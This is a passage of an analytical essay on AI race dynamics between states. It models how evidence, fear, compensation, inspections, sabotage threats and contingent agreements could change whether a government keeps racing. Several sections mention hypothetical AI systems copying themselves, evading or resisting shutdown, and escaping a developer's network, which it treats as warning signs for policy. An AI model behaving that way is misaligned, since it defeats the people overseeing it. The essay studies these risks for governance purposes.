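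| A | 2% | 5% | 2.6 | 5.8% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 4 | 43% |
| C | 0.01% | 5% | 526 | 0.03% |

C needs evidence more than 130 times as strong as B does. Even if an analyst correctly concludes that C's problem is its belief, evidence may not solve it.

Single observations are rarely that strong. A test that always catches a dangerous system but also flags 1 percent of safe ones has a likelihood ratio of 100, which would raise C's estimate to only 1 percent. Weaker evidence can accumulate, because the likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply. Two failed tests with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would stop B, and six would stop C. Six laboratories that run the same flawed test on the same system are not independent, and together they provide hardly more evidence than one.

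C also has little reason to delay its program to run more tests in search of such evidence. If a state updates consistently, the average of its possible future estimates must equal its present one, so the probability it assigns to its estimate ever reaching p* is at most p ÷ p*. That limit is 40 percent for A and B, but only 0.2 percent for C.

C's choice depends heavily on its confidence in its experts. Suppose it admits a 1 percent chance that they have misunderstood the technology, in which case the danger would be 20 percent. Its estimate then rises to about 0.2 percent, and the likelihood ratio needed to change its choice falls from 526 to 25. Reminding C that the designers of Castle Bravo wrongly believed one of their isotopes would stay inert might therefore do more to change its choice than a failed safety test would.

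### How far evidence has moved people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough attempt to change minds about AI risk, a historical baseline from April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists who were worried about AI.

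Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and had to summarize each other's views on video calls. They also estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics' shift corresponds to evidence 1.2 times as probable if AI is unsafe as if it is safe, and the concerned group's to evidence about 1.3 times as probable if AI is safe as if it is unsafe. Even these shifts overstate the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the reaction of policymakers and the public to GPT-4, which had just come out. Each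 side could summarize the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

The participants also forecast how particular events before 2030 would change their estimates. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but expected to respond to demonstrations. If independent evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents, the figure would be 1.3 percent.

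These changes imply likelihood ratios of about 10 and 13. Evidence that strong would stop both A and B, but even the stronger evidence would leave C's estimate at about 0.1 percent. Whether such evidence would stop one of the actual sceptics depends on that person's threshold. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who starts at 0.1 percent and stops at 1 percent needs a likelihood ratio of 10, so the evaluators' finding would be just enough. Stopping at 5 percent would take a ratio of 53.

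The evaluators' finding would barely change the concerned group's median estimate, which was 25 percent with the finding and 23 percent without it. The median would change more, falling to 2 percent, if most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed on a theoretical way to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend. That agreement would be evidence of safety with a strength of about 16. State E would need a strength of only about 5 to want to race even against a rival that held back, so sharing evidence can start a race as well as stop one.

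The study was small, and its organisers deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly with each other, so other people may be easier to persuade. The figures for future events are predictions of how people would respond, and their responses may differ when an event happens.

Since then, AI has progressed faster than many forecasters expected. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to a September 2025 follow-up described in You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

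Sceptics who learn they were wrong about the speed of AI progress may not become much more worried about the danger. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 0.12 percent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10 percent if it didn't. To such a person, evidence that AI is powerful is only weak evidence that people will lose control of it.

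People who know less about the subject are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

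Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed the same survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Most respondents, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times.

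Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average estimate rose by 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. A cabinet new to the subject may therefore be easier to persuade than its scientific advisers, although a good speaker on the other side might change its mind back.

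The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and many already put the danger at around one half, so few of them resembled State C. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. This ratio compares two hypotheses about whether the audience's estimates rose, so it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

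### When the receiver distrusts the sender

A government that receives a warning from its rival has to ask whether the rival would have issued it even if AI were safe, as a bluff to slow the receiver down. Suppose the rival would certainly give a warning if the danger were real, and let d be the receiver's estimate of the probability that it would give the same warning if AI were safe. The likelihood ratio of the warning is then 1 ÷ d.

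If the receiver thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a bluff, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 10. More alarming tests wouldn't raise that ratio, because the receiver sees only the warning, and a bluffer can describe alarming tests too. State A will ignore the warning if it puts the chance of a bluff above 39 percent, and State B if it puts it above 25 percent. State C will ignore it unless it puts the chance below about 0.2 percent. Hardly any government trusts a rival that much, so C would probably have to see the evidence for itself.

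Something similar can happen even when no one suspects lying. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1 percent if superforecasters as a group came to see at least a 5 percent chance of extinction from AI. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, but the median sceptic's would not change.

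Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that each group trusts its own authorities much more than the other group's. That is plausible, but one question was about superforecasters becoming more worried, while the other was about safety researchers becoming less worried. A sceptic at 0.1 percent has little room to become less worried, whoever reassures them. A fairer test would be to ask the sceptics what they would do if the researchers' estimates doubled.

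Prior beliefs can also affect how people interpret an event. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who already fears AI may imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that only technically counts as resistance. The two would assign different likelihood ratios to the same announcement. An analyst predicting a government's response therefore has to estimate how strong the evidence will look to that government, which may find it far weaker than the sender does.

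### Whether evidence can change a threshold

In the calculations so far, evidence changes p while p* stays fixed. Much of economics relies on a similar assumption. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Separation of Utility and Beliefs* (2001) presents a general model of choice that separates utility from beliefs, motivated by the view that "tastes are constant, whereas beliefs change with new information".

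A good argument for this view is that no test of an AI system can show how large a chance of ruin a government should accept. Attitudes to risk also seem to be partly a personal trait. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) cites a study of 20,000 Germans in which people's attitudes to risk in different areas of life were correlated at around 0.5.

Economists have tested the claim by studying people who lived through crashes or violence. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel compared how American households invested between the 1960s and 2007 with the stock returns they had lived through. Households that had experienced low returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks, and those that did own stocks put less of their savings into them. Recent returns mattered most. They estimated that the 2008 crash would reduce the share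 of 30-year-olds who own stocks by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20 percent, and that most of the effect would fade after 30 years.

This does not show that p* changed. Someone who has lived through a crash may avoid stocks because they have become more afraid of losses or because they expect more of them, and Malmendier and Nagel did not try to separate the two. The published version of *Depression Babies* reports in its abstract that people who had experienced poor stock returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, so at least some of the effect probably came from beliefs. Nagel told LaPlante (2011) that a follow-up project would try to work out how much.

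Later studies have examined both expectations and risk attitudes. Hoffmann and Post (2012), in *How Return and Risk Experiences Shape Investor Beliefs and Preferences*, matched investors' brokerage records with monthly surveys and found that good returns raised both their expectations and their tolerance for risk. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2024), in *What makes depression babies different*, ran an experiment in which some investors lived through a simulated crash and others learned about it from graphs. Those who lived through it took less risk afterwards, but neither their expectations nor their measured risk preferences changed discernibly. A change in behaviour may therefore not be clearly attributable to a change in either p or p*, at least as researchers currently measure them.

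Guiso and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a change in risk attitude, because they asked about a gamble with known odds. They surveyed 666 clients of an Italian bank in 2007 and again in June 2009, after the financial crisis. Each client imagined choosing between a guaranteed sum and opening one of two doors, one hiding 10,000 euros and the other nothing. On average, clients would give up the gamble for about 4,030 euros in 2007 but for only about 2,790 in 2009. The crisis had not changed the gamble's odds, so gloomier expectations about the stock market cannot explain the difference.

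Losing money doesn't explain the clients' increased caution well either. Clients who lost nothing in the crash became about as cautious as the rest. So did retired people and government employees, whose incomes were fairly secure. The clients' expectations for the stock market fell, but the changes in their expectations had no statistically significant correlation with the changes in their caution.

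Guiso and colleagues suspected that fear makes people less willing to take risks, so they showed some students five minutes of a gruesome horror film. These students then demanded about 27 percent more compensation for taking a gamble than students who had not seen the film. The effect came entirely from those who disliked horror films. The film contained no information about the gamble, so it probably did not change the students' estimates of the odds.

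Fear may have made the thought of winning nothing more painful, or it may have made people give more weight to the empty door even though they knew the odds. Guiso and colleagues cannot tell which. Either effect would lower p* in the race model, the first through the curvature of utility and the second through something like Buchak's weighting of probabilities.

Research on violence also uses lotteries with stated odds, but its results differ. Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014), in *Violence and Risk Preference*, interviewed Afghans in December 2010 and analysed the choices of 816 of them. They asked a randomly chosen third of the participants to recall something that had frightened them in the past year, and asked the rest about a happy or ordinary event. Everyone then chose between hypothetical lotteries in two tasks. The safer option was a certain 150 Afghanis, about a day's wages,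 in one task and an even chance of 150 or 450 in the other. The riskier option in both was a chance of 450 or nothing.

Neither having lived near a successful insurgent attack nor recalling fear had a significant effect alone. But people who had lived near an attack and recalled fear became more willing to gamble. This effect was almost three times larger when neither option was certain than when one was, so their preference for certainty grew. Callen and colleagues conclude that violence had made people more susceptible to triggers without changing their risk preferences as such.

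Vieider (2018) disputes their finding about certainty. *Violence and Risk Preference*, a comment on their article, reports new tests designed to separate a preference for certainty from random choice, and the results favoured random choice. If many of the Afghan participants were partly guessing, the effect of fear could also be less meaningful than it looks.

In Kenya, violence after an election interrupted a survey of more than five thousand young people, so researchers could compare those interviewed before and after it. *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* reports that the violence sharply increased their risk aversion, as measured by hypothetical lotteries. Callen and colleagues mention similarly conflicting results in earlier research, where people became more willing to take risks after Hurricane Katrina and the civil conflict in Burundi but less willing after natural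 disasters elsewhere.

The Italian, Afghan and Kenyan results are evidence that risk attitudes can change. But the people in these studies had lived through something frightening, recalled it or watched it on a screen, so the studies do not show that an argument or a set of test results can change risk attitudes.

### What a frightening AI incident might do

A serious AI accident would be evidence about the danger, and it would also scare people. The Italian study allows a rough calculation of how the two effects could combine. The average price of the gamble fell from about 4,030 to 2,790 euros, which means that γ in the curvature formula used earlier rose from 0.24 to 0.46. The table applies the same change to the three states, assuming that each has a γ of 0.24 before the accident and that catastrophe leaves nothing.

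| State | Threshold before | Threshold after | Likelihood ratio needed before | Likelihood ratio needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 3.6% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| B | 50% | 39% | 4 | 2.6 |
| C | 5% | 3.6% | 526 | 372 |

If the accident has a likelihood ratio of 3, State B's estimate rises to 43 percent. That is below its old threshold but above its new one, so B stops. An analyst who assumed B's risk attitude was fixed would have predicted that B would continue. Fear has little effect on C, which still needs evidence more than a hundred times stronger to stop.

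The calculation depends on a change in bank clients' attitudes to money, and ministers deciding about national survival might react more strongly or not at all. If the Afghan results carried over, fear might instead make a government more willing to gamble, especially if it was unsure of its rival and so could not count on restraint to keep it safe. The accident might also show how powerful AI has become, which would make winning more attractive and raise the threshold.

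It is also unclear how long a change in risk attitudes would last. Callen and colleagues cite one study in which such changes faded within a year and another that found effects up to nine years after a disaster. A government that stops only out of fear may start again once the fear passes, even if its estimate of the danger has not fallen.

### Learning from a rival's restraint

Governments can also get evidence from each other's choices. If a rival slows down, it may have seen alarming results in its private tests. But it may also just be cautious, in which case its restraint is not evidence about AI.

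Suppose a rival that acts on its tests has an 80 percent chance of slowing down if the danger is real and a 10 percent chance if it is not. Its restraint then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which would raise State A's estimate to 14 percent and State B's to 67 percent, so both would stop. A rival that is cautious by preference would slow down regardless of its test results, so its restraint has a likelihood ratio of 1.

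An observer who thinks the two kinds of rival are equally likely would expect restraint 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 55 percent of the time if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.6, too low for the rival's restraint to stop either A or B. It would stop A only if A put the chance that the restraint comes from taste below 26 percent, and B only if B put that chance below 12 percent.

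More observations don't always clear up the confusion. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, study rational people who face the same decision one after another. Each has some private information and can see what earlier people chose. Earlier models assumed that everyone wanted the same thing, and showed that people can end up in a herd, copying their predecessors and ignoring their own information. Once a herd forms, further choices give observers no new information.

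Smith and Sørensen let preferences differ in their model and found another way for learning to fail, which they call confounded learning. Beliefs can settle at a point where "history offers no decisive lessons for anyone". People continue to make different choices, but the mix of choices would be the same whichever possibility were true.

In an AI race, this could happen if some states responded to alarming tests by speeding up, perhaps because they feared what a more careless rival would build. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium. Suppose such a state has a 10 percent chance of holding back if the danger is real and an 80 percent chance if it is not, the reverse of the rival described above. If the two kinds of state are equally common, 45 percent of states hold back whether or not the danger is real. An observer who could not tell the two kinds apart would learn nothing about the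 danger from watching a hundred states, even though each had acted on its own evidence.

In Smith and Sørensen's model, the share of each type that chooses each action changes as beliefs change, and learning stops if the shares reach a balance like this one. Their result concerns a long sequence of decisions, whereas two governments in a race make only a few major ones. For those governments, the more immediate problem is that a single act of restraint could come from either evidence or preferences.

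A rival's decision to keep racing is just as ambiguous. State E might take it as a sign that the rival's tests went well. With the probabilities in the first example, that would lower E's estimate from 20 percent to 5.3 percent, almost to its threshold. But a rival like State B may have seen the same alarming results as E and decided to gamble. If E mistakes B's risk tolerance for evidence of good test results, it will become less worried for no good reason.

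A state can learn much more from a rival's choices if it knows the rival's estimate and threshold. If State B stops, and nobody has paid it to stop or changed what it would gain by winning, its new evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least 4. Applying that ratio would raise State A's estimate from 2 to 7.5 percent, and A would stop too. If A stops first, B can infer only a ratio of at least 2.6. That would raise B's estimate to 39 percent, and B would keep racing.

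## Choosing a lever under each diagnosis

When evidence alone will not stop a state from racing, other governments can change what it gains by restraint or loses by racing. In the simple rule, a state races when its estimate of the danger, p, is below 1 − u, where u is the value of mutual restraint on a scale from catastrophe (0) to a safe win (1). Evidence raises p. Compensation raises u by making restraint better, and a smaller prize raises u by making victory less attractive in comparison. A threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing. Assurance changes a state's estimate of how likely its rival is to hold back.

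### How much more restraint must be worth

A state stops once u, the value it places on restraint, is greater than 1 − p, where p is its estimate of the danger. State A puts the danger at 2 percent, so its u must rise from 0.95 to above 0.98. The table gives the same calculation for the gambler B, the confident State C and the fearful State E.

| State | Value of restraint now | Value needed | Rise needed | Rise as a share of what winning would add | Rise needed after evidence of strength 3 |
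|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 60% | None |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.07 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.05 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.80 | None | None | None |

If A and B would gain equally from winning, the same concession would stop either of them, even though the value of restraint has to rise ten times as much for B as for A. This is because each rise is measured on the state's own scale. A dreads catastrophe so much that it values winning only 0.05 more than restraint, whereas B values it 0.50 more, and each state needs a rise equal to 60 percent of that difference.

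C's rise is also small on its own scale, but it is nearly all that winning would add. C is hard to compensate as well as hard to persuade, because it is almost certain that it would win safely and so will stop only for something almost as good as winning.

### Compensation and shared benefits

A government could offer its rival money, market access or a share of the benefits of AI that they later build together. Either the leader or the laggard could make the offer. Aarne and Petrie point out that a laggard could make concessions to a leader that sees no reason to join an agreement.

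Paying a state to stop is harder than working out how much to pay, because both sides must also have a reason to keep their word. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a leader and a laggard that both want to be first to "transformative" AI. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to continue once the laggard is too far behind to catch up. A laggard that foresees the payments ending will refuse the deal.

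Their solution is for the leader to share some of its less advanced technology as it makes new discoveries. This keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep sharing. But in one of their examples, the deal works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more ahead would rather stop sharing.

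Stafford and Trager compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy in return for a promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, although alliances also help explain that. The comparison is less reassuring about loss of control, because in the model only the laggard stops, while the leader continues until it has transformative AI. One developer without a competitor is still probably safer than two in a race.

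The type of concession offered in exchange for restraint also matters. Domino Theory reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to consider loosening its export controls on AI chips in exchange for a safety pact with China. Chris McGuire, who worked on those controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it catch up. Chips are an awkward concession because they also help the recipient cheat. They don't reliably make a developer more careful either, because according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as computing power increases. Lowering tariffs instead would avoid this problem.

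### A smaller prize

Governments can also reduce what the winner gets. If the values of restraint and catastrophe stay the same, A stops once winning has lost 61 percent of its value and B stops at 75 percent, but C continues until the loss reaches 99.8 percent. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. By their formula, lowering it from 1 to 0.7 halves how bad a catastrophe must be for evenly matched states to be willing to pause together, from 1.6 times the value of a safe win to 0.8 times.

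A promise to share the gains and respect the loser's sovereignty would make winning less valuable and losing less frightening. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) use "enmity" to mean how bad it is to lose to the rival. In their model, reducing enmity never increases the risk of disaster. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage.

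The winner might be strong enough to break its promise. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do in advance that would bind it once it had overwhelming superiority. He mentions the possibility of building AI systems that must refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build successors without that rule, but he doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits.

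Rules that don't change the prize for winning may do little to slow a race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but lets the companies develop AI as fast as they like. In Gan's model of three labs, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. A common limit on capability research would lower it to 4 percent.

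Gan finds that open publication could in principle remove the prize. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, labs publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### Assurance for a state that fears its rival

E already prefers restraint to racing if its rival also holds back. It needs to be only more than 21 percent confident that its rival will do so, so credible assurance is enough. The same assurance would not stop A, B or C, since each would race even against a rival that held back. Any deal with them will still need it, though, because the values in the table apply only if the rival is restrained.

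Inspections can provide assurance even when they are far from perfect. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), two countries each get 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other finds out too late, but if inspectors catch it in time, both countries race and it gets 1. With a 32 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Any higher chance of detection makes complying the better choice.

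At that level of monitoring, 68 percent of secret programs would still succeed. Inspections this weak therefore protect a country only if its rival does the calculation and decides not to cheat.

A pause needs more monitoring the longer it lasts. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret program that starts later progresses faster. At first, a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, but two years later it would need less than six. Inspectors then have less time to find the program, so they must look harder. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are much less reliable than the trend.

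Inspectors also need to see what developers have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Detection deters cheating only if the country that discovers it would respond. In Gan's main example, that country would resume development. Gan also tries the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which an immediate race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the other country cheat than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The leader's threat to resume development becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause. A government that publicizes its fear of a race may therefore make its threat less credible.

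### Sabotage and sanctions

Threats are meant to lower the payoff of racing rather than raise the payoff of restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a great power would attack a rival's AI program before letting that rival achieve superintelligence alone. Delaney explains that these attacks could range from hacking a training run or sabotaging data centres to missile strikes and even nuclear detonations.

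An attack that merely returned a state to the position it would have had under restraint would not deter it. The state could try to win and, if the attack came, be no worse off than if it had never tried. To deter, the attack must leave it worse off than restraint. If an attack would leave its target 0.10 below the value of restraint, and would come before control could be lost, it deters when its chance of success is above:

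- 23 percent against A
- 33 percent against C
- 75 percent against B

B is the hardest to deter because it has the most to gain and is willing to gamble. If B thinks the attack has less than a 37.5 percent chance of success, no punishment will stop B, even one as bad as catastrophe. C is easier to deter than to persuade because it dreads ruin but doesn't expect AI to cause it, and it may find the threat of missiles more believable.

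A threat also has to be credible, and Delaney gives several reasons for doubt. The country making the threat may fear retaliation and nuclear escalation. There is no clear point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so the racing state can advance in small steps. It could also move its data centres underground or spread training across many sites. But an attacker can begin with cyberattacks, which would show it was serious and leave time to negotiate.

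Delaney considers the case in which China threatens an American program. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks delay the American program by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

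A threat is the wrong lever against E. E races because it fears its rival, and a threat from that rival gives it more reason to be afraid. Delaney thinks a country worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own program, and that a stable outcome depends on verification. Those limits and verification would be enough for E without the threat.

Sanctions can slow a rival's program even if they don't change the rival's views. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's discoveries reach the follower increases the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity adds only 1.3 months. The leader can use the extra time to pause safely, but a follower like E might see the sanctions as preparation for a race.

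### Combining evidence with payment

Evidence that fails to stop a state can still reduce the payment needed to get it to hold back. Evidence of strength 3, such as the failed safety test described earlier, raises B's estimate from 20 to 43 percent. Restraint then has to be worth 0.57 to B instead of 0.80, so the payment has to raise its value by about 0.07 instead of 0.30. If other governments reduce the value of winning instead, they have to cut it by a quarter rather than three quarters.

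Suppose an analyst thinks a government is equally likely to be A or B. A package that would stop either without evidence has to raise u by 0.30. If the government turns out to be A, 0.27 of that was unnecessary. The analyst could instead recommend sharing evidence of strength 3, which costs 0.05 to prepare and disclose, and paying only if the government keeps racing. A would stop at once, and B would need a further 0.07. To keep the sums simple, assume that a given rise in u costs the same for both. Then:

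Average cost = 0.05 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.07 ≈ 0.09

This is less than a third of the cost of the large package. The saving is also large if the analyst measures payments as shares of a victory, because the single package is worth 60 percent of a victory to either state and the later payment to B only 14 percent.

The plan holds up fairly well if the government suspects exaggeration. If the government treats the evidence as having a strength of only 1.5, A needs a payment of 0.02 and B needs 0.23. The average cost rises to about 0.17, still well below 0.30.

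The more serious objection is that A can pose as B. After seeing the evidence, A puts the danger at 5.8 percent and slightly prefers to stop, but if it keeps racing, it may be offered 0.07 to stop. Stopping is only 0.008 better for A than racing, so A risks little by waiting for an offer. Even if A had to race to the end when no payment came, waiting would be worthwhile as long as A saw more than about a 10 percent chance of being paid.

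One answer is to offer the evidence and the smaller payment together. This costs 0.12 regardless of the state, so A gains nothing by pretending. If A would pretend anyway, the two-step plan also costs 0.12 and takes longer. The two-step plan is cheaper only if A has a reasonable chance of responding honestly.

How much the lost time matters depends on how close dangerous AI is. In Gan's calibration, a race at full speed lasts 18 months, but three quarters of the accumulated danger falls in the last three months. Waiting for a government's reaction therefore does fairly little harm early in the race. Near the end, it could use up most of the time in which stopping would help, so the combined offer is better.

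### Contingent agreements

C's confidence makes it expensive to compensate and hard to persuade, but it also lowers the price of a contingent agreement, in which the parties decide in advance what they will do if a particular event happens. They can sign one without agreeing on whether the event will happen. *It's a Bet!* describes such an agreement as a bet that builds on the negotiators' differences, and argues that negotiators are most likely to create one if they explore those differences thoroughly.

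The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* describes a builder who promises to finish a room in two months and a homeowner who doubts it. They could agree on a 5 percent bonus for finishing on time and a 5 percent penalty for finishing late. A builder who expects to finish on time should be happy to sign.

In AI policy, such promises are often called if-then commitments. A developer or government agrees to take a burdensome precaution if AI shows a specified dangerous ability. Two rival states, for example, could agree that both will stop if any AI system escapes its developer's network and resists shutdown.

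Suppose C thinks this has a 1 percent chance of happening. C would lose at most 0.05 by stopping, so its expected loss from the promise is at most 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. That is a hundredth of what C would lose by stopping today. The agreement gives the worried side something valuable in return, because C would stop in many of the cases where the danger is real.

B already takes the danger seriously. It might think a system is 95 percent likely to escape at some point, but that its engineers will probably regain control. B would then learn almost nothing from an escape, which would raise its estimate of the danger from 20 percent to 21 at most. Promising to stop if a system escapes would be almost the same as promising to stop now, so B would want a payment of at least 0.275, compared with 0.30 for stopping today. Contingent agreements exploit a difference in beliefs, but B races because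 it accepts the risk.

A government's response to such an offer can therefore indicate how likely it thinks the danger is. A government that calls the danger negligible but won't promise to act if a clear warning sign appears may be less confident than it sounds. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that offered an artist royalties, which suggested that the company feared poor sales. Similarly, a government that will accept only a very extreme sign as the trigger may expect milder ones.

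The hardest part is making C keep its promise. Even if C believed that danger always began with an escape, seeing one would raise its estimate of danger only from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. That is still below its 5 percent threshold, so C would prefer to keep racing and would gain about 0.04. The Harvard Program on Negotiation calls contingent contracts self-enforcing because the parties don't have to renegotiate after a surprise. But while a homeowner can take a builder to court, no court could make C stop, so the parties would have to arrange inspections and penalties before the sign appears.

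Aarne and Petrie discuss AI chips that could enforce rules themselves. They want rules that can start out permissive and become stricter if evidence confirms a risk, as a contingent agreement requires. That would not work if chip owners could refuse updates, because owners would accept only those that loosened the rules. The alternative is to start with strict rules and relax them as particular uses prove safe, but C would then have to give up most of its program from the beginning.

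The sign also has to be hard to hide, because a country whose own laboratory produces it has a strong reason to keep quiet. The Harvard Program on Negotiation warns that the other party may have information you lack. A government might readily promise to stop after an escape because it has already decided not to report one. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become, which would help each judge whether the other was approaching a dangerous system. The paper also recommends tracking AI hardware and developing ways to monitor chips, so that governments could restrain development if they ever judged it necessary. C could support these preparations without changing its mind about the danger.

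### Sharing safety techniques

Unlike sharing evidence, sharing a technique for keeping AI under control reduces the true danger, but it also makes racing more attractive to the state that receives it. Suppose a technique cuts the danger from 20 percent to 4. If B is racing anyway, sharing the technique with it greatly reduces the danger. If E is holding back under an agreement, the technique lowers its estimate below its 5 percent threshold, so it will want to race. The danger then rises from almost nothing to 4 percent.

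People take more risks when an activity becomes safer, an effect economists call risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets are usually still worthwhile despite this effect, but competition can make it stronger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Trager and four co-authors in which developers trade safety for performance. When a technique makes every system safer, developers can respond by deploying more powerful systems, which in some cases cancels the technique's entire benefit.

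Larger safety improvements still help, because once developers have reached the highest performance they can practically achieve, they can't take further risks to gain an advantage, and any additional safety reduces the danger. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety techniques may be most useful to developers who care little about safety, because they are already maximizing performance. Small improvements are riskier when given to developers who are limiting performance out of fear. In some cases in the model, an improvement makes disaster more likely overall, but Modeling Cooperation considers these cases very unlikely in practice.

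Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern among states, and in their model an increase in overall risk is less unusual. Each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In an example with fairly low enmity, what they do depends on the chance that the powerful version causes a disaster each time a state deploys it:

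| Risk from the powerful version | Safest stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait while one is ahead, and deploy only the weaker version if they draw level |
| About 17% to 20% | The laggard waits, but both deploy the powerful version if they draw level |
| Below about 17% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can |

Research that lowered this risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 would make disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop being careful. Further improvements would then reduce the danger, since neither state could become any more reckless. When enmity is high, states abandon caution even at higher levels of risk, so new safety techniques are more likely to help.

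Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a technique until it makes the technology much safer, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states use it instead. Delay would be a mistake if the rival is already racing as fast as it can, because each month without the technique would then add danger without preventing any.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable conclusion. In their model, safety research determines how capable AI can become without any risk of disaster. If the research advances faster, a firm that stays within this limit gives up less profit. In the earlier example, safety research moved at half of the firms' top speed, and racing was the only stable pattern when the disaster rate was below 0.5. If it moved at three quarters of their top speed, that cutoff would fall to 0.25, so restraint would become possible at a rate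 of 0.4, for example. The models differ mainly because safety research reduces the profit a cautious firm gives up in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it makes a reckless deployment less dangerous in the other.

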